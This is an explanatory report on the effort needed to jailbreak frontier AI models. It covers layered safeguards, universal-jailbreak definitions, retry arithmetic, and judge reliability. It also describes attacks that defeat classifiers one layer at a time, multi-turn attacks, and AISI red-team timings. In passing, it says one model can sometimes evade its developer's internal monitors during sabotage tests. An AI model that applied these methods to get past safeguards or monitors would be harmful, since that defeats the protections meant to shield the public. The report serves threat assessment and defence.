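# How much work it takes to jailbreak a frontier AI model, and what that means for threat assessment

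## What is a reliable jailbreak, and why measure the work behind it?

Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude can answer questions about biology, chemistry and computer security at the level of a specialist. Some of those answers would help a person make a weapon or break into a network, so the companies that run the models add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets the model to give that help anyway.

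Companies and governments also pay people to look for jailbreaks. This is part of red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system with permission to find and fix its weaknesses. Red-teamers who test the most capable models, called frontier models, increasingly report how much work a jailbreak took as well as whether they found one. They measure that work in hours of expert time, dollars, or queries to the model.

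### What a jailbreak has to get past

A hosted model runs on the developer's own servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. That gives the developer several places to put a safeguard.

The innermost is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. How well this works varies a good deal between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

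Developers surround the model with classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that score text for danger and can block it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first generation, trained on examples that a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. One classifier scores the user's prompt. Another scores the answer as the model writes it, estimating at every token (a word or piece of a word) whether the whole answer will turn out harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the classifier stops the answer. Anthropic says the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86%, with refusal training alone, to 4.4%.

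A weakness remained, because an answer can look harmless by itself but mean something quite different when read with the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore had one classifier score the question and answer together. To save money, they ran a cheap check first, so that in one version the expensive check handled only about a tenth of the traffic. They also added probes, which are small detectors that use the model's internal activity. OpenAI has used detectors of this sort since GPT-5.6.

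Classifiers also block harmless requests, which limits how strict a developer can make them. The first generation raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, while the 2026 system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Developers sometimes choose to block more harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, deliberately block many requests that are probably benign.

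Current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a developer can screen that too. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of four companies' models by the research group FAR.AI, recommends such screening as a defence against misuse. But OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning mainly to catch the model taking unauthorised actions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage.

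Developers can also act against accounts after an answer has gone out. They search their logs for suspicious patterns across many interactions (batch-level monitoring) and ban accounts. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it rates as higher-risk.

Most of these safeguards stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that basic techniques remove the refusal training with few resources, users can disable the other layers, and the developer can no longer patch vulnerabilities. Figures for the effort needed to jailbreak hosted models therefore don't apply to models with published weights.

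Getting past the layers is no use to an attacker if the answer is bad, and jailbreaks often make answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, with and without two attacks of a general kind that had evaded the older classifiers. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. Random guessing among the four options would score about 25%. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers more than the average loss, since it suggests that attackers can find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

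### One answer, one request, a whole domain

A headline that calls a model "jailbroken" can refer to any of three achievements, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

The smallest jailbreak is a single harmful answer. Models respond a little differently each time, so repeating a request may be enough to get one. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that in early government tests, four models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when testers repeated the same attack five times. Some requests are also much more likely to succeed than others. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies uses this to explain why people on Twitter often post a model's toxic output soon after its developer's safety document shows it to be robust. Both can be accurate, because companies harden their models most against a subset of misuse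 requests.

A jailbreak that works repeatedly on the same request is more impressive, because luck no longer explains it. It may still unlock nothing else, and how much a jailbreak unlocks can matter a great deal, as the brief withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions. Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

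According to Anthropic, the episode involved a minor jailbreak. The company said the technique had reached only into the safety margin, and that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic is hardly a neutral judge, but its categories are useful. The company distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

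A universal jailbreak, the hardest of the three achievements, is a reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or hacking. Sharma and colleagues single it out because a non-expert building a weapon would need the model's help with nearly all of the many steps. The answers would have to be dependable, because a non-expert can't check scientific claims, and specific, because general knowledge isn't enough to carry out a technical procedure.

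The definition of "most" varies between tests. Sharma and colleagues set ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak had to get answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give, scored against a checklist for each question. No participant achieved this in the main test, though participants did extract some harmful information. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got answers to more than five by the same half-detail standard. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains. The strength of the claim "no universal jailbreak found" therefore depends on which definition the testers used.

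### The arithmetic of many answers

A jailbreak with a 75% success rate will usually fail at least once for someone who needs answers to ten different requests. If each request succeeds independently with probability 0.75, seven or eight succeed on average, but the chance that all ten do is 0.75^10, or about 5.6%.

Retrying changes the picture. If a request fails only when three separate attempts at it all fail, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.25³, or 98.4%, and the chance of a full set of ten rises to 85%. In general, with success probability *p* per attempt, *r* attempts at each request and *k* requests, the chance of a full set is (1 − (1 − *p*)^*r*)^*k*. For ten requests:

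| Success per attempt | One attempt each | Two attempts each | Three attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5.6% | 26% |
| 75% | 5.6% | 52% | 85% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% | 99% |

These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, which may not be true of real safeguards. If a classifier always misses three-quarters of the topics in a domain and always catches the rest, the success rate is still 75%, but retrying a blocked topic never helps. The chance of getting answers on all of ten randomly drawn topics therefore stays at 5.6%, however many attempts are made. A jailbreak might instead work on every request or on none, depending on whether the developer has patched it yet. In that case, a 75% chance that it still works means a 75% chance of getting all ten answers.

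Retries also help only if the attacker can recognise a failure. The novice whom Sharma and colleagues have in mind would notice a refusal but could easily miss a wrong quantity in a fluent answer, and would then have no reason to ask again. Each blocked attempt also leaves evidence that account enforcement can find.

The same arithmetic applies to defenders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) scores the model against an attacker with a budget of *n* attempts, and the model passes only if all *n* fail. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, a hundred attempts produce at least one harmful answer 63% of the time, but a hundred attempts at each of ten requests produce all ten answers only about 1% of the time. So a screenshot of one bad answer is weak evidence that a model would help someone complete a long project.

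### Why effort became the measure

The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so asking whether a model can be broken no longer distinguishes one model from another. Anthropic considers complete robustness probably impossible. It claims instead that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce", and checking that claim requires measuring how much work a jailbreak takes.

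Whether testing turns up a jailbreak can depend on who does it. In a bounty programme for one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues built, no one found a jailbreak that made it answer every question in full detail. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Expert time is the most intuitive unit, but it comes in two forms that are easy to confuse. Time to jailbreak is the working time that one expert or team needs to find a first universal jailbreak. Pooled red-teaming hours are the combined time of all participants in a test, whether or not anyone succeeded. The "thousands of hours" in the title of Sharma and colleagues' paper are pooled hours, which the researchers estimated from usage logs at between 3,242 and 7,417. This total measures the group's effort and doesn't show how long its best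 member would have needed to find a universal jailbreak.

An advantage of measuring the work in money is that the measure can cover automated searches. Timm and colleagues estimate the average dollar cost of finding one universal jailbreak by randomly searching combinations of existing techniques. Where their search found none, they give a statistical lower bound on the cost.

Queries are a useful unit for comparing systems that received different amounts of testing. Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the single classifier that scores question and answer together. The rate fell by about half, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand queries, but the lower figure rests on only two discoveries and could easily have come out differently. Queries also don't convert neatly into hours of work. The two-stage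 version, which uses less compute, had the same rate of 0.009, yet red-teamers needed an average of only 33 hours to find a high-risk vulnerability in it, less than for the single classifier.

A figure in any of these units also depends on the kind of attack used. A static attack is fixed in advance. It can include a follow-up message, as long as that message is sent whatever the model replies. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes approach based on the target's responses. Timm and colleagues ran only static attacks. They found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they warn that this does not guarantee security. OpenAI runs both kinds on Astra, with its production classifiers switched off to test the model alone. Its static prompts came from automated attackers instructed to beat earlier GPT models, so those models' poor scores on them are to be expected. The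 adaptive test is closer to what a determined person would do.

All of these measurements concern what it takes to create a jailbreak once. Reusing an existing one can take far less. Anthropic separates the two in the draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that it published after the Fable 5 episode. "Discoverability" covers how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, from zero for one that takes months of specialist work to full marks for one that is already public. "Ease of weaponization" covers the effort and skill an attacker who has the technique still needs to turn it into a working attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, makes a similar split between ease of discovery and ease of deployment in version 1.0 of its own framework (described by Kumari in *Explained*, November 2026).

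Those who might do either kind of work include lone individuals, terrorist groups and states, and Timm and colleagues cite cases of all three misusing models. A state can pay specialists to develop a jailbreak, but a lone novice may have to wait for someone else's to leak.

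## Why does refining a jailbreak over many rounds take so much work?

Most jailbreak attempts fail. Cunningham and colleagues recorded one high-risk vulnerability for roughly every 53,000 queries against Anthropic's older classifiers. An expert therefore works in rounds of trying a jailbreak, judging the result and revising the jailbreak.

Before those rounds, the expert has to learn how the target behaves and come up with something to try. Once a candidate does well, the expert has to retest it on new requests, and if the developer patches the weakness, part of the search starts over. Red-teamers gave Cunningham and colleagues a single figure for how long a jailbreak had taken to develop, and that figure had to cover all of these stages.

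### Learning the target and producing candidates

An attacker has to find out which requests the model refuses and what other safeguards surround it. To produce candidate jailbreaks, the attacker also has to choose among an enormous number of possible approaches. Timm and colleagues counted more than a hundred million ways to combine the 67 techniques in their collection. Experts choosing among them found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random selection did, although neither method broke the two strongest models. The hours an expert spends on a jailbreak don't include the earlier practice the expert relies on.

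The data-labelling company Scale AI recorded this work in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Experienced red-teamers, typing into an ordinary chat window, had 30 minutes for each of 240 harmful requests. Up to three people tried each request separately, up to two reviewers checked the results, and an automated classifier then checked them again. Successful attempts took an average of 12.6 to 17.3 minutes, depending on the defence.

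That average leaves out the failures. Against one of the defences, the red-teamers succeeded on 70.4% of requests, and their successful attempts averaged 16.5 minutes. If each failed request took one half hour, the red-teamers spent about 29 minutes per success, not counting review. The targets were also much easier to jailbreak than a current hosted system, because they were experimental defences built into a small model, Llama 3 8B, with no separate classifiers around it.

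Jailbreaking took longer in a second experiment, on biosecurity, where the model had undergone unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers dropped that limit and stopped after a combined 240 hours. The success rate was still lower than any in the first experiment. Li and colleagues suspect that attackers need experience in the field to extract highly technical knowledge, though the two experiments also differed in their defences and grading.

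### Judging whether an answer is any good

A refusal is easy to recognise, but it is harder to tell whether a long, confident answer contains what was requested or only sounds as if it does. Scale AI's automated classifier wasn't equipped to make that distinction in biosecurity, so the researchers graded every submission in the biosecurity experiment by hand.

Anthropic's red-teamers get help judging answers that an attacker wouldn't have, because Cunningham and colleagues scored the answers they obtained against those of a model without safeguards. Someone working alone has nothing to compare an answer with, and must either know the subject or find someone who does. The hours measured in such tests therefore don't include some of the work an outside attacker would face.

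Automated judges take little work to use, but some miss many harmful answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judges with human verdicts on 596 answers. A classifier built for the purpose caught 97% of the harmful answers, though about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general-purpose language models caught between 6% and 65%. A tester who relied on the worst of them would discard nearly every jailbreak prompt that worked.

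*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results. Four automated judges did only slightly better than chance on average when checked against more than 6,000 human labels. The sample was hard because it included only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals. But a red-teamer faces much the same sample when deciding which apparent successes to keep.

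Some attacks generate thousands of answers and keep the one the judge rates most harmful. With that many tries, the judge will eventually rate a harmless answer as harmful, which inflates the attack's success rate. Even the human labels in the study recorded only whether the model complied, so instructions that would fail in practice still counted as harmful.

How often a jailbroken answer is wrong depends partly on the model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's models, using five sets of biology and other science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its score. Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7%, which would leave an attacker with far fewer errors to catch.

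The loss in real use is probably larger than 7.7%. The researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the one that scored best, which an attacker can't do without an answer key. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 on an agentic task, the average loss was 40%. Still, Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on bad answers in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low.

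### Why one good test is not enough

Suppose a tester wants a jailbreak that works on at least 8 requests out of 10. The tester tries 200 candidates on ten requests each, and every candidate truly works half the time. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten successes and failures, 56 contain at least eight successes (45 with eight, 10 with nine and 1 with ten), so each candidate has a 5.5% chance of passing by luck. About 11 of the 200 will pass, even though they are no better than the rest.

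If we add one good candidate that works 90% of the time, it has a 93% chance of passing a test like this. The table shows the results for all 201 candidates over three rounds, each with ten new requests.

| Rounds passed | Mediocre candidates left (of 200) | Chance that the good one is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 86% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 80% |

After the first round, the tester has about twelve candidates, and at most one is good. A second round removes nearly all the bad ones. A third makes it almost certain that any remaining candidate is good, but by then there is a one-in-five chance that the tester has discarded the good one. Timm and colleagues also put their candidates through a series of tests.

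The first round takes 2,010 queries, but later rounds take far fewer, with about 120 for the second. The work in later rounds comes from writing new requests and judging the answers. The requests have to be new because a candidate jailbreak may work on the first ten requests by chance.

A judge that misses harmful answers makes the search even longer. The best of the three general-purpose models in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* caught 65% of them. If a judge with that catch rate raises no false alarms, a candidate that works 90% of the time will appear to work 58.5% of the time. Its chance of passing the first round drops from 93% to about 14%, so the tester will probably discard it and keep looking.

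A jailbreak that survives all this has worked only on the system as it was during the tests. Timm and colleagues note that companies patch prompts that circulate widely. A tester may then have to produce new candidates, though some of what they learned about the target will still hold.

### How little a block reveals

To improve a jailbreak attempt, a tester needs some idea of why it failed. Often the only response is a notice that the system blocked the request. The tester can't tell from this whether the wording was close to working, whether the problem was the approach or the particular request, or whether the model would have given a useful answer without the block.

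Information theory gives a rough measure of the problem. A yes-or-no result carries the most information, one bit, when both outcomes are equally likely. If a system blocks 99 candidate jailbreaks in 100, each try yields only about 0.08 bits on average, because the tester can nearly always predict the result. The tester would need at least twelve such tries to learn as much as from one test with even odds.

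Layered safeguards give the tester even less information. If a classifier blocks a request before it reaches the model, the tester doesn't learn how the model would have responded or whether a later classifier would have caught the answer. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers make all refusals look alike, so that an attacker can't tell which safeguard blocked the request. When the paper was written, Anthropic's API for Claude Opus 4 disclosed which safeguard was responsible, and an outsider could work it out for GPT-5.

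Uninformative refusals have a drawback, since a biologist with a legitimate question can't tell what went wrong either. But they can greatly increase an attacker's work because they make it harder to deal with the layers of defense one at a time.

### When layers add effort and when they multiply it

If two layers each let 1 candidate in 100 through, an attacker who can work on them separately needs about 100 tries to get past each, or 200 in all. An attacker who must get past both at once, and can't tell which one is in the way, needs about 10,000 (100 × 100). At one minute per try, 200 tries take a little over three hours and 10,000 take about four working weeks. A third layer of the same strength would raise the totals to 300 and one million.

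The lower figure holds only if the attacker knows which layer blocked each attempt and whatever defeats the first layer keeps working while the attacker changes the rest. The higher figure depends on the layers failing independently. If the candidates that fool one classifier usually fool the other, an attacker might get past both in not much more than 100 tries. This could easily happen with two classifiers trained on similar examples.

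McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute and the research group OATML built and tested a layered system in which one classifier checked the user's request to an openly available model, Qwen3-14B, and another checked the model's answer. The second classifier didn't see the request, so an input that fooled the first couldn't directly fool the second too. The researchers set the classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which favours the defender but is far too strict for most products.

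The most effective of three existing attacks had a success rate of 0% against this system on a set of clearly harmful requests. The researchers then developed an attack that targeted the layers one at a time, using knowledge of which layer had blocked each attempt. The best of its four variants succeeded on 71% of the requests, counting a request as a success if any of 40 attempts worked.

They also considered an attacker who can't see which layer is responsible. For this case, they developed the attack on a substitute system they fully controlled, then tried it on the real target, where it succeeded on 33% of requests. To save time, however, they chose the most promising versions by checking them against the target's individual layers, which such an attacker couldn't do.

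These results fit the idea that an attacker gains a lot from separating the layers, but they don't test the arithmetic directly. The attack that scored 0% wasn't designed to get past the classifiers and didn't adapt after failures, so it was weaker in other ways too. Developing the staged attack also took 507 hours on an H100, a high-end chip, compared with 15 for the transferred attack. The parts of the staged attack interfered with one another, and it did worse than the existing attack against the model with its classifiers removed. The figure of 200 tries leaves out the work of making the pieces function together after an attacker has beaten each layer separately.

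The test system's output classifier read only finished answers, whereas the classifiers on Anthropic's commercial systems score an answer while the model is writing it. McKenzie and colleagues say their transferred attack would be ineffective against that design. But they also found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by working on one component at a time, so the approach isn't limited to laboratory systems.

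### What extra turns buy the attacker

An attacker can also spread the work over several messages, which is one form of sequential strategy, an attack made of ordered steps. In 2024, 91.6% of the successful attempts by Scale AI's red-teamers on the 240 general requests took more than one turn of conversation. Automated attacks had a 0% success rate against one of the defences in its developers' own tests, but the red-teamers succeeded on 70.4% of requests. Against the three other defences, the red-teamers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than the combined rate of six automated attacks.

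Those automated attacks had only one turn each, so the comparison mixes the effect of extra turns with the effect of having a person run the attack. Li and colleagues warn against treating it as a direct comparison of human and automated attackers. The comparison did show that a defence could look nearly perfect against single prompts and still fail in a conversation.

Newer models show a similar gap. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for Cisco, sending them 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in which the attacker could adapt along the way. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits if customers think the models need more protection. The table gives results for six of them. Its last column divides the multi-turn success rate by the single-prompt rate. The single-prompt figures for the two Amazon Nova models are calculated from the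 gaps that Conley and Chang report.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 4.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | 2.6 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | 0.45 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | 0.23 |

Single-prompt attacks on the five Claude models succeeded 2.2% to 3.6% of the time, while multi-turn attacks succeeded 11.2% to 16.2% of the time. A setting could matter as much as the choice of model. With reasoning switched on, Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. An earlier Cisco study of eight models with published weights found the same general pattern, with multi-turn success rates two to ten times the single-turn rates, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco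 finds*.

For the Nova models, by contrast, attacks succeeded less often in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test, which is a reason to be careful with the whole table. An attacker who is allowed several turns can always stop after the first, so extra turns can't by themselves make success less likely. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the choice of prompts or the way Cisco counted successes, since each conversation contained nearly five "attacks" on average. The multi-turn results rest on 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model, and attacks within one conversation aren't independent, so the true margins of error are probably wider than the published ones.

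Conley and Chang acknowledge that they tested models without the filters and other controls of a finished product, chose many prompts because they were difficult for models, and didn't recheck the recorded outcomes. Many of the prompts concerned hate speech, profanity or specialised advice, so a success in this test is a much smaller achievement than a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. The test also didn't include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Chang told Help Net Security that the extra safeguards in real products reduce the risk but don't remove it.

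*MultiBreak* (2026) offers a somewhat closer comparison because it starts from the same harmful aims for both conversations and single prompts. Conversations again succeeded more often. But a conversation also gives an attacker more chances to retry, and published success rates often include many retries.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five published multi-turn methods on 159 harmful requests, first allowing up to 50 exchanges with the model and then only 10. On GPT-5, one method's success rate fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, while another's was nearly the same under both limits (24.1% and 24.8%). Some methods therefore depend on having many exchanges much more than others.

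The choice of judge made an even bigger difference. When Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if three automated judges agreed, the first method's rate with the larger budget fell from 81.1% to 20.8%. With the smaller budget and all three judges, it was 11.3%, so most of the original figure had come from extra searching and a lenient judge.

Extra turns make each attempt more work but often make it more likely to succeed. At Cisco's rates for GPT-5.4, one success takes about 36 single prompts or about four multi-turn attacks on average, so the multi-turn attack saves work if it takes less than nine times as much effort as a single prompt. Successful human jailbreaks in Scale AI's dataset average 5.4 prompts per conversation. If attacks on GPT-5.4 were about that long, each success would take less work with the extra turns. For Claude Opus 4.5, the break-even point is about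 five times the effort, so there would be little or no saving. On Nova Lite, by the same calculation, the extra turns would be wasted.

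## How many hours do skilled people need against current models?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published times ranging from ten minutes to just over seven hours for its experts to find a universal jailbreak. Companies more often publish the combined hours of all testers, which run into the thousands. Both kinds of figure can be accurate for the same model, so it matters which one is being quoted.

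### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's best-known result compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. In each test, an expert posed as an attacker and looked for a single jailbreak that would make the system comply with a high proportion of requests about biological misuse, one of the subjects that companies defend most heavily. This took 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than 7 hours on the later one, which AISI rounds to a 40-fold increase. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

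The two tests involved different kinds of work, though. The expert found and applied an already public vulnerability against the earlier system, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one. Ten minutes is therefore closer to the time needed to reuse an attack, while seven hours is the time needed to develop one. If nobody had published the first attack, breaking the earlier system might have taken an hour or a day. The ratio doesn't show that inventing a jailbreak became forty times harder, but it still reflects a real improvement, because a developer that blocks the known attacks forces an expert to invent a new one.

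Luck also affects search times, and AISI gives only one time per system. If two systems are equally hard to break, and each hour of searching has the same chance of success regardless of the hours already spent, the chance that one search takes at least *k* times as long as the other is 2/(*k* + 1). For a ratio of 42, the chance is just under 5%, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap. For a ratio of 10, it is 18%, so luck can't be ruled out.

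AISI's experts were also getting better at their job. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, whose team at AISI does this testing, says that whenever defenders make progress, his team develops more sophisticated attacks. The later system probably faced a stronger attacker than the earlier one, and someone with only the older skills might have needed more than seven hours. If so, the comparison understates how much the safeguards improved, and hours from different years aren't directly comparable. Davies calls time a "pretty rough" metric and says the team is working on better ones.

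AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks as overriding safeguards across a range of harmful request categories. But the 40-fold comparison covered only biological misuse, so it doesn't show how long it would have taken to get help with hacking from either system.

AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the measure doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Accuracy is probably the smaller concern, since AISI reports that its universal jailbreaks extract information nearly as accurate as a similarly capable model would give without safeguards. Timing an expert can't show whether a novice could act on the answers, though AISI does expect that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack.

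### The same model can take five hours or ten minutes

AISI found gaps nearly as large between systems of the same age, and even within a single system. The table combines the 40-fold result with the approximate times from Davies's talk. The talk's summary gives only a ratio for published weights.

| What differs | Easier to jailbreak | Harder to jailbreak | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | Earlier system, 10 minutes | Later system, over 7 hours | 42 |
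| Type of request, same model | Other harmful requests, 10 minutes | Biological misuse, 5 hours | 30 |
| Developer, recent models | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Access | Published weights | Hosted model | 15 |

The developer comparison is the weakest of these results if it rests on one search per model, since by the formula above two equally strong models would differ that much about 18% of the time. But AISI's other observations support it, and they don't depend much on the luck of a single search. In its latest testing for the 2025 report, basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak.

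According to AISI, the gap between developers usually depends on how much each company has spent on building and testing its defences, and on which products it chooses to protect with the best of them.

The gap between types of request has a similar cause. Some safeguards, such as an extra classifier for biology, cover only one category of misuse, so the others rely on the model's own refusals. Categories with few harmless uses are also easier to defend, because the developer can block requests aggressively without annoying many customers. Coverage can be uneven even within a category. AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

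The type of access matters even among hosted models. Some developers let customers train a hosted model further on their own data, or reach it through an interface that lacks some of the usual safeguards. AISI warns that both can add vulnerabilities that are difficult to fix. A jailbreak time measured through the ordinary app may not apply to these kinds of access.

AISI finds little sign that models get harder to fool as they get smarter. It compared models' scores on GPQA, the set of science questions described earlier, with how well they resisted attacks collected in a public competition that it ran with the security company Gray Swan. Differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). Davies says more capable models do a bit better, but the difference is nowhere near the 40-fold change.

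This comparison measures the average success rate of a collection of attacks, not the time an expert needs to find a new one, and Davies himself calls GPQA a flawed benchmark. I find the comparison between types of request more persuasive.

Both times are for the same model, so a difference in general capability can't explain why one kind of request took thirty times as long as the other. AISI adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands inputs that a weaker monitoring model can't.

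### Cyber safeguards in 2026

More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for the model's safeguards against malicious hacking in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced prohibited content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in multi-turn agentic tests. That is a stricter result than success on most requests, although OpenAI chose the queries.

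OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI couldn't verify the final configuration because the version it received was misconfigured. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the system before those updates, and the card has no comparable figure for the version released in April 2026. OpenAI says the released version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other external testing. That is good evidence that the patches worked on those jailbreaks, but we can't infer from it how long an expert would need to find another.

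Six hours is close to the seven that AISI reported for biological misuse a few months earlier, but the difference doesn't show a decline, since the figures come from different domains and probably different developers' systems. A better comparison is with the ten minutes that Davies gave for requests outside biological misuse, though it is only suggestive because he didn't say which requests he meant. OpenAI had been adding cyber monitoring over several releases, and by GPT-5.5 the extra layers seem to have made a universal cyber jailbreak take several hours.

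For the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI describes several rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed the system in response. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some of them let the model complete long tasks as an agent, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. These also appeared to preserve its performance on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI says it has worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

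"Within hours" is less precise than "six hours", but success in every round is more informative than a single search because it shows that the fixes in one round didn't prevent a new jailbreak in the next. We don't have a time for each round, so we can't tell whether the work was getting harder. FAR.AI's static attacks found no universal jailbreak in the same model, which illustrates how much an expert gains by adapting.

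OpenAI points out that AISI had help a real attacker wouldn't get. AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and saw in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI also gave AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and switched off certain mitigations and enforcement so that testers could examine one component at a time.

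This objection is serious because the classifier labels give an attacker the information that a refusal alone doesn't. In the earlier example of two layers, an attacker who couldn't work on them separately needed 50 times as many tries. If the same factor applied here, a jailbreak that took AISI five hours would take an equally skilled outsider 250 hours. An outsider would also risk account bans.

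The true factor is probably smaller. A factor of fifty is right only if the layers fail independently, and they may not. OpenAI aims for independence in biology by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, but it doesn't report how independent the layers are. Outsiders can also sometimes work out which layer stopped them, as McKenzie and colleagues did with GPT-5. AISI's times for Sol therefore probably underestimate how long an equally skilled outsider would need, but by an unknown amount. Running the same test with two similar teams, and showing the labels to only one, would give a much better estimate of the difference.

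OpenAI also argues that a jailbreak may be less useful than it sounds. Serious hacking with a model takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and OpenAI says the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each turn needs its own jailbreak. This depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose each turn succeeds 90% of the time and the task takes 50 turns. If one failure ends the whole task, only about 0.5% of runs will finish, and the attacker will need about 194 runs on average. If the attacker can retry the failed turn, the task takes about 56 attempts on average, and the effort rises only in proportion to the number of turns.

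A jailbreak that keeps working throughout the task avoids the problem. AISI found jailbreaks that allowed long agentic tasks in Sol, so OpenAI's argument offers little reassurance about those jailbreaks. The argument would apply to the narrower jailbreaks that OpenAI says it worries about less.

OpenAI's measurements suggest that its cyber monitoring has more gaps than its biological monitoring. On deliberately difficult examples, the full system caught 94.8% of high-risk biological content and 80.6% of high-risk cyber content, so it missed about four times the share in cyber (19.4% against 5.2%). An expert searching for a weakness would do better than these averages imply, because they were measured on a fixed set of examples.

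The monitoring layers matter more because the underlying model seems to have become little harder to jailbreak. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI ran its standard jailbreak tests with the classifiers off, and that Sol was about as robust as GPT-5.5. If Sol took longer to jailbreak than GPT-5.5, the monitoring layers were probably the main reason.

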